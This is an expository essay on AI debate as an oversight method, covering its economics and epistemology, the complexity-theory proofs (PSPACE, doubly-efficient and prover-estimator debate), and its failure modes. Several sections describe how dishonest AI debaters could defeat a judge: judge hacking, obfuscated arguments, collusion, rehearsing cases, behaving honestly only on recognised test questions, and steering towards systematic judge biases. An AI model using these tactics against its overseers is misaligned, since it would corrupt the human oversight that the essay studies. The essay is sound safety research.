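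AI debate creates a further problem for Goldman's inference from better performance to greater expertise, and from greater expertise to a true conclusion. The two debaters may be copies of one model, in which case neither has greater expertise. If experimenters assign the sides, an expert may be defending a false answer. When the copy defending answer A performs better, the most likely explanation is that A was easier to defend. This is evidence for A only if true answers are generally easier to defend than false ones.

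Asking more models for their opinion would help only if they had reached it independently. Goldman's example of opinions that are not independent is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Ten copies of a debater have the same training and the same blind spots, so they are more like those followers than like ten experts. Levy points out that novices can seldom tell how independent real experts are, since scientists rightly rely on one another's work.

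The judge of an AI debate does know the debaters' interests unusually well, since each earns its reward by winning.

### When opposed interests bring out the truth

Economists have studied what a decision-maker can learn from people with a stake in the decision. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models people who can leave information out but can't lie, because their information is verifiable.

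Sometimes a single interested party will reveal everything. Suppose a company knows how long its battery lasts, from one year to ten, and can either publish a certified figure or say nothing. If buyers assume every unpublished figure is one year, any company with a better battery will want to publish. This works because buyers know the company has a figure and wants it to be high. Buyers who haven't thought about it may take silence to mean an average battery, and then companies with bad batteries will keep quiet.

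Milgrom and Roberts found that competition isn't generally enough to protect a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. For example, two companies whose batteries share a defect might both hide it. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarize the condition for all the information to be revealed as somebody wanting the truth known, whatever it is.

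A zero-sum debate meets this condition if the debaters defend different answers, one of which is right. An opponent is also a good remedy for selective evidence, which may be the more common danger, because the opponent can present the evidence that was left out. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that persuasion often needs no explicit lies, only highlighting many pieces of evidence and ignoring others. But the economists' result depends on verifiable information, so it doesn't cover premises that the judge couldn't check even after an opponent pointed to them.

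Without an opponent, a persuader can do well without lying or hiding anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow's best-known example, from their work on a single sender, is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the result truthfully. The judge thinks it 30% likely that the defendant is guilty and will convict at 50%. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, because then

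P(guilty | incriminated) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5.

The judge now convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those convicted are innocent. Although the judge knows exactly how the investigation works and updates correctly on its result, only 70% of the verdicts are right, the same as if the judge had acquitted everybody without an investigation. A defence lawyer who could order further tests would change this outcome, because the judge is barely willing to convict and even a slight doubt would lead to an acquittal.

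### A model of when truth-telling wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, apply the same kind of analysis to AI debate. In their simplest model, the world is a long list of features and the question is about some function f of them, with a value between 0 and 1. Both debaters see every feature. They give answers a₁ and a₂ and then take turns revealing features, up to N each. Kovařík and Carey assume that the debaters reveal features truthfully, because an opponent could point out any lie and the judge could then check it and penalise the liar. The judge's final belief, written f̂, is the average value of f across all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by how probable the judge thinks they are. The first debater's reward is

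u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

and the second debater gets the negative of this. Each does well by giving an answer closer than its opponent's to what the judge ends up believing.

If the answer depends on no more than N features, the judge reaches the right answer, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With even one more feature, the judge can get it wrong. Suppose the question is whether all ten bolts on a bridge are sound, and they are. The judge gives each bolt an even chance of being sound, and each debater has five turns. The honest debater reveals five sound bolts, while its opponent uses its turns to describe the paintwork. The judge then puts the probability that the other five are all sound at (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, and concludes that the bridge probably has a faulty bolt.

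The judge in this model learns nothing from what the debaters leave out. A judge who reasoned like the suspicious battery buyers would do much better. The opponent needed to reveal only one faulty bolt to win, and it had five chances to do so. If it knew the state of every bolt and wanted to win, but revealed no faulty bolt, then none was faulty.

Some questions are also difficult because one more fact can reverse the answer. Suppose the question is whether the number of faulty bolts is odd. If each bolt has a 50% chance of being faulty, the judge stays 50% confident in either answer until the last bolt is checked. If the judge expects very few faulty bolts, each new one reverses the verdict, and the judge is confident every time. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, because the honest debater may need several turns to explain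 away a problem raised in one. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether reversing the order of speaking makes a large difference to the rewards. If it does, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

Debates go better when the arguments are pieces of evidence that are independent of one another given the answer, as the pros and cons of a car roughly are. The judge can then multiply their likelihood ratios. Each debater should present its strongest evidence, and the order of speaking doesn't matter. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, the evidence for A has likelihood ratios of 4, 3 and 2, and the evidence for B has ratios of 3 and 1.5 in B's favor. With two turns each, the judge ends at odds of 12 to 4.5, or 73% for A. All the evidence together would have supported 84%, and the difference is due entirely to A's third piece of evidence, which there was no time to present.

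### What surviving an opponent is worth

The opponent's silence about the bolts was conclusive because the opponent knew everything. A real opponent sometimes misses a flaw and sometimes persuades a judge to reject a sound argument, so its failure to defeat an argument is weaker evidence that the argument is sound, by an amount we can calculate.

Suppose a debater can produce a convincing case 99% of the time when it is right and 98% of the time when it is wrong. A convincing case then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. A judge who starts at even odds should move from 50% to about 50.3%, however convinced they feel.

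Now add an opponent that defeats 80% of the false cases and 5% of the true ones:

P(convincing and survives | true) = 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94

P(convincing and survives | false) = 0.98 × 0.20 ≈ 0.20

The likelihood ratio is now about 4.8, and the judge's confidence should rise to about 83%. A defeat would be stronger evidence in the other direction. Its likelihood ratio is (0.99 × 0.05)/(0.98 × 0.80), or about 0.06, which would leave the judge at 6%. In either case, nearly all the information comes from the gap between the opponent's 80% and its 5%, and almost none comes from the debater's own persuasiveness.

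Small changes to the opponent or the judge can close that gap.

| Situation | Survives if true | Survives if false | Likelihood ratio | Judge's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| Opponent defeats 80% of false cases and 5% of true ones | 0.94 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 0.83 |
| The same opponent, but the judge misses half of its successful objections | 0.97 | 0.59 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
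| Opponent defeats 80% of all cases, true or false | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| Debater rehearses ten cases and presents one that survives | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.1 | 0.53 |

A judge might miss objections because it favours the debater's answer, or because it summarises what a critic says instead of checking it, as some model judges do. The opponent that defeats 80% of true and false cases alike is good at winning, perhaps through judge hacking, so a case that survives it is no more likely to be true. In the last row, the debater privately tries out ten cases against a copy of its opponent. Each false case has a 20% chance of surviving, so if the ten fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The debater can then choose a case that the opponent can't defeat, even though the opponent is as good as before.

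The 83% therefore depends on the assumptions that the opponent was trying to win, that it knew enough to find the flaws, and that the judge could recognise a good objection. The opponent's success rates must also hold for the kind of question under debate and for the kind of case the debater chose to present. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters may collude if their rewards are not strictly opposed, in which case an argument's survival would be very weak evidence. The judge's initial confidence matters too, since a judge who began at 10% should be only about 35% confident after the same debate.

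### Persuasive AI as a reason for doubt

An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop trusting the support for a belief, without being a reason to think the belief is false. The blindfold was one, because it gave you a reason to stop relying on the speaker but no reason to think the cars were different from the description. Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, argues that highly persuasive AI will create this kind of defeater for beliefs people form through argument in general.

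McKenna (2026) argues in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* that developers can optimise AI for persuasiveness because people can tell when something has persuaded them. Optimising it for truth is harder because people often can't tell what is true. McKenna therefore expects AI systems to get better at arguing for any conclusion, including false ones, and a growing share of the persuasive arguments in circulation to be bad. At some point, being persuasive will no longer indicate that an argument is good. Deller compares this with a test jewellers used to identify diamonds by how well they conduct heat. The test worked until manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, a gem that also passes it.

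Deller doesn't claim that the mere possibility of error undermines a belief, a claim that would lead to general scepticism. *Defeater Goes External* similarly argues that a suspicion alone can't defeat a belief, and that a defeater needs at least as much support as the belief it defeats. But the judge of an AI debate has more than a suspicion, because the judge has usually been told that one of the two debaters is arguing for a wrong answer.

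McKenna accepts that there is a defeater but thinks it has a different source. He argues that even if AI is no more persuasive than people, there is a defeater if it can produce competent arguments on every side of every question with almost no effort, because nobody could then scrutinise more than a few of them. The moissanite example supports him, since one fake that passes the test does little harm and the trouble began when there were a great many. He also points out that intellectuals argue persuasively for incompatible conclusions, so many of their arguments must be bad. If we can still learn from them, it may be because good human arguments take effort and are fairly scarce.

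In *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025), McKenna is less worried about the individual reader, and sees nothing irrational in changing your mind because a chatbot gave you good reasons. The two positions are compatible. Learning that persuasive arguments are often bad does little to weaken a judge's grounds if the judge checked a short proof from an AI, because the judge wasn't relying on the proof's persuasiveness. A judge who relied on an overall impression that the case was strong has much weaker grounds after learning this. In the calculation above, Deller worries that the 98% will approach the 99%, and an opponent helps prevent that. McKenna's worry about quantity is closer to the ten rehearsed cases. A debate limits how many arguments reach the judge, but not how many a debater can try out beforehand.

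### Whether argument favours truth

The survival calculation assumed that false cases are easier to defeat than true ones. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gives reasons to expect this in *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged him in the comments.

Ngo takes up the comparison with Go and argues that one line of debate can stand in for all the lines the debaters might have followed, if the debaters are strong and the judge is strict enough to count a loss on one point as a loss overall. He thinks debates between people work badly because people make honest mistakes, so a judge can't treat every mistake as a lie. A better comparison would be a debate in which each side could consult a large team of experts before every statement.

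Ngo also draws on Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier's theory that human reasoning evolved for convincing others and evaluating their arguments. He argues that if reasoning that evolved this way could still produce science, debate may lead towards the truth even when the incentives aren't quite right. Yudkowsky objected to Ngo's first summary of the theory, which said that reasoning evolved to win arguments. He argued that nobody gains by inventing a new kind of argument until listeners can already recognise it as good, so the ability to recognise it must first have been useful for something else. He added that if arguments were only for winning, there would be no reason for persuasive arguments to be useful for building a spaceship. Ngo agreed and clarified that listeners had been trying to tell correct arguments from incorrect ones all along.

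Yudkowsky's other objection is more serious. People's ability to recognise good arguments developed against persuaders of human strength, and he expects it to fail against a much stronger search for convincing arguments. Let V be how good an argument is, D the error in a person's impression of it, and U = V + D how good it seems. If V and D are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, an argument that scores 3 on U has an average V of 1.5. If the variance of D is 10 instead, an argument that scores 11 has an average V of only 1. Even then, the arguments that seem best are better than average. The objection is strongest if people's errors are much larger for some kinds of argument than for others, because a search for the highest score will favour those kinds. Early search engines, for example, ranked pages by how often they contained a word such as "omelet",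 which worked until spammers began to fill pages with the word.

Ngo accepted this too, and gave it as a reason to want debate, which he hoped would let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. He expected debate to fail at some level of AI ability, but hoped that by then it would have helped researchers find a better way to align AI. He said he had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified.

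The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. Yudkowsky's example was a single AI whose sentences a person rates, with no opponent to object, so it leaves open how much an opponent would help. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that the comparison with Go holds here, because a statement in a debate can exploit the person keeping score, whereas no move in Go can change how the score is counted. A commenter called William_S suggested having people evaluate each step separately, as they can in a mathematical proof, so that no step is too hard for them to judge. Yudkowsky seems right about arguments that a judge evaluates by general impression. His objection has much less force against a step small enough for the judge to check, but many arguments may not break down into such steps.

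### Whether the judge must first trust the debate

Suppose debate does favour the truth on some class of questions. Must the judge have a reason to think so before their verdict can be justified?

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer has any evidence of this. Internalists hold that justification depends on the reasons available to the person. Two judges might read identical transcripts in two laboratories, one with an opponent model that is good at finding flaws and the other with a faulty model that let this case through by accident. A reliabilist can say that only the first judge is justified, but an internalist would say that the two are equally justified or unjustified because they have the same reasons.

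Reliabilists have to say which process they mean. The judge might be "following a debate", "following a debate about chemistry" or "believing whichever debater sounds more certain", and these may differ greatly in how often they lead to the truth. Another worry is that reliabilism makes it too easy to establish that a source is reliable. *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* (Melchior 2024) discusses Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who wants to know whether her petrol gauge works. She sees that it reads "full", believes on that basis that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. If the gauge is reliable, each step she took is reliable too, so reliabilists seem forced to accept her conclusion. But a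 broken gauge would have produced the same perfect record, so the record is no evidence that hers works.

A developer would be making Roxanne's mistake if they ran 200 debates, accepted every verdict and announced that debate had been right 200 times. Nobody would do this openly, but it could happen unnoticed if the answers used to mark the debates came from a model trained using earlier debate verdicts. Melchior distinguishes bootstrapping that is transparent to the listener from bootstrapping that is not. A listener who doubts the gauge can see the problem if told that the tank must be full because the gauge reads "full". A listener told only that the gauge read "full" and that the tank was full may reasonably suppose that somebody checked the tank some other way. Anyone who reads that a debate protocol is 90% accurate should therefore find out where the correct answers came from.

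In a 1986 article, William Alston called arguments of this sort epistemically circular. The premises need not include the conclusion that the source is reliable, but one has to rely on the source to get the premises. Alston thought that such an argument can still justify its conclusion if the source really is reliable, and that we may have no better argument for basic sources such as sense perception. But a crystal-ball gazer could defend the crystal ball in the same way.

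Debate is not a basic source, so its defenders don't have to settle for this. Melchior's alternative is to check one thermometer against another that the listener already trusts. Similarly, developers can check debate verdicts against measurements, proofs or records that don't depend on debate. Those checks rely on perception and arithmetic, but so does everything else the judge believes.

Internalists and reliabilists may each be partly right. A judge could have a justified belief without being able to show that the protocol is reliable, as Pryor holds about justification in general. But Melchior argues that a person who doubts a source should, to be consistent, suspend judgment about the information it provides. A judge who knows that one debater is probably defending a falsehood has reason to question whether the protocol is reliable, and so do developers deciding whether to train on its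 verdicts. Telling the developers that the verdicts are justified if the protocol is reliable doesn't help them decide.

### What a track record can support

Suppose developers run debates on 100 questions with independently known answers, and the judge is right on 90. If the questions are a fair sample of some larger set, the protocol's accuracy on that set is probably between about 83% and 94%. This gives the judge, or anyone else, a non-circular reason to trust the next verdict on a similar question, provided judges without a debate would have done worse. The same tests can supply the numbers for the survival calculation if experimenters assign debaters a mix of true and false answers and count how often the opponent defeats each kind.

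People most want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody knows, but tests of the judge's accuracy never include such questions. Arguments about them may rely on more premises that the judge can't check. The debaters may also be stronger than those in the tests and better at finding the judge's weaknesses. A debater that could recognise test questions might argue honestly only on those. Even for the kinds of questions tested, a good record is weak evidence about rare failures, since an error rate of 1% is still plausible after 300 debates without an error.

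Predictions can add a little to the record. Goldman notes that a novice who can't assess an expert's statement when it is made may be able to assess it later. Almost nobody can check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but people can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. Ngo thinks that debates would be much better if debaters could make empirical predictions, because predictions help resolve confusing arguments. If a debater argues that an alloy is unsafe and predicts that it will crack at −40°C, the judge can check the prediction against a laboratory test.

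Each extension still depends on the new questions being similar enough to the old ones. Levy thinks all trust in experts grows this way. A good record on undergraduate chemistry gives a judge some reason to trust debates about graduate chemistry, but much less reason to trust a debate about a problem no chemist has solved.

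## What proofs about ideal debaters let a judge infer

A track record on test questions supports trust only in results on similar questions. A mathematical proof about debate can cover every question in some class, including those whose answers nobody knows, as long as the debaters and the judge behave as the proof assumes. Irving and colleagues published the first such proof with their 2018 proposal. In it, ideal debaters narrow their disagreement to a single step, which a judge with limited computing power can check.

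### A judge who can add two numbers

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the sum of 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 6, 8 and 6. Bob correctly says it is 41, and Alice says it is 43. The judge can add only two numbers at a time, and has time for only one addition.

Bob asks Alice to split her total. She says the first four numbers add up to 17 and the last four to 26. Bob accepts the 17 but says the 26 should be 24. Alice then splits the 26 into 4 + 6 = 10 and 8 + 6 = 16. Bob accepts the 10 and disputes the 16. The judge adds 8 and 6, gets 14, and rules for Bob.

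Wherever Alice put her error, a wrong total means that either her sum for one of the halves is also wrong or the two sums don't add up to her total. In the second case, Bob would have asked the judge to check that addition. The method also works for much longer lists. Adding up 1,048,576 numbers takes 1,048,575 additions, but it takes only 19 splits to get from the full list to a pair that the judge can add.

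The judge now knows, without taking either debater's word for it, that 8 + 6 is not 16. This refutes Alice's case for 43, but it doesn't show that the sum is 41. Bob's answer also depends on the 17 and the 10, which the judge hasn't checked. If the first four numbers added up to 19 instead of 17, the sum would be 43, for a reason Alice never gave. The judge has reason to accept the 17 and the 10 because Alice did. She wanted to win and could add, so she would have said so if the first four numbers had added up to 19.

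### From sums to PSPACE

Computer scientists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. A problem is in the class P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

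Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. Working alone, H can answer only questions in P. If Alice can show it a solution, it can handle NP. If Bob can reply, H can handle questions of the form "is there a statement by Alice that no reply by Bob can defeat?" As the debaters take more turns, the questions take the form

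∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

The formula is true exactly when Alice can force a win, meaning she can make some statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies in x₁, she can make a further statement x₂, and so on until H rules for her. A textbook theorem shows that every yes-or-no question in PSPACE has this form for some H, with a number of turns polynomial in the question's length. So for any PSPACE problem, designers can choose a judge for whom Alice, arguing for "yes", can force a win if the answer is yes, and Bob can force a win if it is no.

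For example, suppose the question is how many primes are below 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰. Nobody could test every number in that range. But Alice can state the total and the count for each half of the range, and Bob can pick a half where her count is wrong. They split that half the same way, and after 100 halvings they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can quickly test to see whether it is prime.

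Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, and they don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem is about which debater could force a win, but a judge sees only one transcript, and the debaters may not have played well. Suppose Bob had mistakenly challenged Alice's claim that the first four numbers add up to 17. She would have split it into 8 and 9, and if Bob had then disputed the 8, the judge would have added 3 and 5, found that she was right, and ruled for 43. Kovařík and Carey call the difference between a debate's outcome and the true answer the debate error. In this example, the error would be 2, even though the judge's only check was correct.

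### What an unchallenged claim is worth

The judge accepted the 17 because of what Alice would have done if it had been wrong. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, used a similar addition problem to ask whether any sensible instructions would let a judge reason like this. He objected that the obvious instruction, to vote for whichever answer seems more likely to be true after the debate, gives the debaters no incentive to support their claims.

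If the judge doesn't trust the debaters, it can check only one of the sums in the transcript, which is too little to settle the total. If the judge does trust them and they choose their own answers, it will tend to believe whoever answers first, because that debater can take the true answer and leave its opponent with a false one. The judge will then tend to dismiss the opponent's objections, and may see even a proven mistake as a slip that doesn't affect the answer. In both cases, a debater who splits a total gives its opponent more to attack and gains little. Demski wrote a mock debate in which the first debater refuses to explain its total, points out that whoever answers first is usually honest, and wins.

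He also considered stricter rules. If the judge treats every unanswered statement as true, the debaters will compete to have the last word. If the first debater to say something demonstrably false loses, the safest strategy is to say very little.

Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of debate, replied that the judge's inference should depend on how many rounds are left. If none are left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters said. If N + 1 rounds are left and nobody challenges anything, the judge should answer as if each debater could have defended every statement it made in a further debate of N rounds. If the debaters disagree about a sub-claim, they debate it, and the judge decides the whole debate on that sub-claim alone. Under these norms, a debater who explains its answer beats one who neither explains its own nor challenges the explanation.

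How much the judge can infer therefore depends on whether a challenge could have led to a claim the judge can check. If Alice accepts a claim that four numbers add up to 17 when plenty of rounds are left, her silence is informative, because a challenge would soon have led to a pair that the judge could add. The judge can infer almost nothing from her silence if the claim is about a million numbers and one round is left, because a challenge would only have produced two claims about half a million numbers each, neither of which the judge could check.

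This answers Demski's objection about incentives, but it separates the verdict from the judge's own opinion. A judge can rule for Bob because 8 + 6 is not 16, but to believe that the sum is 41, the judge also has to believe that Alice would have challenged the 17 if it had been wrong. Christiano acknowledged that assumptions of this kind will be false early in training. Even at the end, he said, the judge knows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He called what the judge can infer from that basically the open research question, and hoped the inference would get stronger as N grows.

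Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the discussion, thought that the judge should vote honestly. She doubted that arguments too large to explain to a person can always be broken into steps a person can follow. But she pointed out that debate could still help with answers that an AI can find much faster than people could and explain in full. For those answers, the judge needn't infer anything from a debater's silence.

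In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the debate rules that a team at OpenAI had developed by the end of 2019, using people as debaters. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. In each round, both debaters supported their positions with two to four short claims and objected to each other's claims. They could concede an objection or challenge it, and the next round was about one of the challenged objections. If the debaters had conceded every objection before the rounds ran out, the judge was to assume that debating any of these objections would more likely than not have shown it to be valid. The judge was also to assume that there were no obvious good objections to the remaining claims.

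The team adopted these rules because free-form debates had failed, even with motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. Dishonest debaters avoided questions and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their arguments. When the rules made them defend one specific claim, they reinterpreted its wording to suit themselves. So the team let each debater question copies of its opponent that couldn't communicate with one another. A dishonest debater then had to settle the details of its argument in advance or risk giving inconsistent answers. Ideal debaters don't face this ambiguity, because the statements in the proofs have exact meanings.

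### How little the judge has to check

The 2018 theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might be able to win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real system could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024; first released in 2023) drops this assumption for the honest debater but still gives the liar unlimited computing power.

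Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that drafts a contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, but having experts read every draft in full would be far too expensive. They proved that if the AI could solve its problem in T steps without having to convince anyone, the honest debater can win in time proportional to T log T. For a million steps, that is about twenty times as much work, ignoring constant factors. The number of human judgments stays fixed, however large T is. They extended the result to human judgments that vary at random, for example because the same person might answer a question differently on another day. In that case, the honest debater wins with high probability instead of with certainty.

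The proof makes two important assumptions. The debaters must be able to predict human judgments accurately, although the protocol doesn't rely on them to report those predictions honestly. The AI must also be able to write out its reasoning so that people could check all of it, given enough time. The theorem guarantees that the debate's outcome agrees with the conclusion of that long and careful check, so the debate can still overlook a loophole in the contract if people would have missed it when checking.

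In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the Debate Query Complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must read to decide correctly. As in the 2018 theorem, both debaters have unlimited computing power, and the transcript can be as long as they need.

Their main method uses a circuit, a network of simple operations on bits called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer. Bob either accepts her result or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, its output and its two inputs, which takes

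log₂(number of gates) + 3

bits. A circuit with a million gates requires about 23. By having Alice write out the judge's own calculation in the same way, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough for every problem in PSPACE. It is also enough for the slightly larger class PSPACE/poly, in which the algorithm gets a fixed hint for each length of question, and for nothing beyond that class.

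The 2026 paper says a judge needs about 20 queries for a million-bit question, however complex the problem is. This seems a little optimistic, because the formula depends on the size of the circuit, and a circuit with a trillion gates would require 43. Still, 43 bits is a tiny part of the transcript. The paper also proves that judges can't manage with far fewer queries. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must be able to query any of them, and a judge who makes k queries can reach at most 2ᵏ places.

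If the judge checked one gate out of a million at random, they would miss a single error 999,999 times out of a million. Checking one gate is reliable only because Bob chooses which one. When Bob accepts Alice's result, the judge has reason to believe it because Bob would have found any error. The proof ensures this by giving Bob unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem for their result.

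### Arguments too long to refute

Real debaters have limits, and Alice can exploit Bob's. She can make an obfuscated argument, which is so long that neither of them can find the mistake in it, even if Bob knows that her conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* after testing debate with human judges and debaters.

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, and every step must be right for it to work. The judge finds each step 99.9% credible. If errors in different steps are independent, the probability that the whole argument is sound is

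0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the judge has no other reason to believe the conclusion and it would be false without the argument, its probability is also 37%. Yet the judge could examine almost any step and find nothing wrong. The 37% figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The probability would be 99.9% if the steps were all right or all wrong together, and zero if no two steps could be wrong at once.

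Bob's failure to refute the argument hardly changes the 37%. Suppose a flawed argument contains exactly one bad step and Bob can only challenge a step at random. He fails to find the flaw 99.9% of the time, while a sound argument survives every time. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.999, so the judge's confidence should rise from 36.77% to 36.79%. A judge following the OpenAI rules would instead have treated this failure as a sign that there was no good objection.

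Bob could complain that an argument this long probably contains a mistake, but he could say the same about a sound argument with 1,000 steps. If the judge accepts such complaints, honest debaters can't use long arguments either, but rejecting them lets a dishonest debater win by making its argument longer.

For example, a computer can quickly show that a large number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose Alice falsely claims that 8,633 is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into four ranges, 2–23, 24–46, 47–69 and 70–92, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Only the last claim is false, because 8,633 is 89 × 97, and Bob can easily find the 89. But if the number had hundreds of digits and Alice used a million ranges, she could make her claims without knowing which was false, and Bob might know that one was false but have no practical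 way to tell which.

The doubly-efficient debate result doesn't cover this case. In that setting, the honest debater can work through the whole computation and compare each step with its opponent's version, but Alice has divided her claim into questions that neither debater can answer.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the protocol so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims as before. Bob, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true. Alice then chooses one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. The debaters receive rewards in every round, so Bob's estimates matter throughout.

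Suppose exactly one of Alice's 1,000 steps is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9%. If Alice picks a step at random and says that his estimate is too low, she is right 999 times out of 1,000, but only by 0.001. The other time she is wrong by 0.999. Under a simple scoring rule that pays her the size of the difference, her gains and losses cancel exactly:

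999 × 0.001 − 1 × 0.999 = 0.

To beat Bob's estimates, Alice would have to know something about where the flaw is. Bob's probabilities are wrong about individual steps, since each step is either true or false, but nobody with Alice's computing power can tell them from accurate ones. Computer scientists call this computational indistinguishability. Alice could try to hide the flaw again by dividing her chosen step into another 1,000 pieces. Each piece would then have only a one-in-a-million chance of being the false one. In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if each round has q sub-claims, Bob's probability in the second round is off by at most 1/q².

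"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims don't affect its conclusion much.

Suppose an auditor is 99.9% sure that each of 1,000 invoices is genuine, with independent errors. The probability that all of them are genuine is 37%, but it rises to 90% if the auditor is 99.99% sure of each, so an argument that they are all genuine is unstable. In both cases it is practically certain that at least 600 are genuine, and one forgery that nobody can find would not change that conclusion.

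An honest Alice who knows that all 1,000 invoices are genuine may therefore have trouble proving it. Bob's estimates are nearly right, but their small errors reduce the probability of her conclusion to 37%. She needs a more stable argument, such as a bank record that independently confirms the total. If there isn't one, the debate may fail to establish a true conclusion. So if Alice loses, the judge may learn only that her argument was unstable. Long chains of deductions seem especially likely to have this problem, because a single mistake can invalidate the conclusion.

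Irving has since explained that stability isn't enough. Alice must also know how to answer her own sub-claims correctly. Otherwise, she could rewrite an unstable problem with so much redundant evidence that it would look stable, even though nobody could evaluate it. Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows, because a much stronger Alice might have found the flaw and could avoid it in ways he couldn't predict. Irving suggests using the same model, or similar ones, for both debaters. This makes it harder for Alice to hide things from Bob, but two copies of a model are also likely to miss the same errors.

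### Errors the judge makes every time

In all these protocols, somebody has to judge the last step. Suppose the judge in the addition example makes only one mistake, believing that 8 and 6 make 16, in either order. This judge is right about 98 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits. But when Alice says that the list adds up to 43 and the dispute narrows to 8 + 6, the judge rules for her. She can win the same way with any list in which an 8 and a 6 form a pair. In these cases, narrowing the dispute replaces a question that has no obvious answer with one the judge always gets wrong.

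A dishonest debater has an incentive to steer towards such questions. It doesn't need to understand the judge's psychology, because training rewards whatever wins, and developers have already seen models learn judge hacking in this way. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that a low error rate on ordinary questions offers little protection, because trained debaters may put a very different distribution of questions to the judge. If people are wrong about 1% of a million ordinary questions, a debater has 10,000 mistakes to choose from. If it can find them, the judge could be wrong in nearly every debate that matters.

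*London Alignment Workshop 2026* mentions a finding by Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic judge biases. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call on cognitive scientists to help with the wider problem of distorted human feedback. Psychologists have found, for instance, that an irrelevant number can pull people's numerical estimates towards it, and that adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others they prefer. People also tend to stop searching once they find an answer that seems good enough. A debater could exploit this tendency in an obfuscated argument by putting the attractive evidence first.

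UK AISI proposes a way for debate to tolerate some errors. In this debate, Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. At the start, Bob chooses a small fraction of possible questions, at most ε, on which he can replace the judge's answer with his own. Alice can then win only if she has an argument that survives errors on any set of questions that small.

In the addition example, let ε be 2% of the pairs of digits, and ignore larger sums. When Alice argues for 43, her argument depends on the judge's mistaken belief that 8 + 6 is 16, so Bob wins by choosing 8 + 6 and 6 + 8 and replacing 16 with 14. When Alice argues for 41, she has to avoid 8 + 6 because the judge gets it wrong. A dishonest Bob might also choose 4 + 6 and 6 + 4 and replace the judge's correct answer with a false one. But Alice knows which pairs he chose, so she can still argue for 41 by rearranging the last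 four numbers into 4 + 8 and 6 + 6, which also add up to 24 and avoid both problems.

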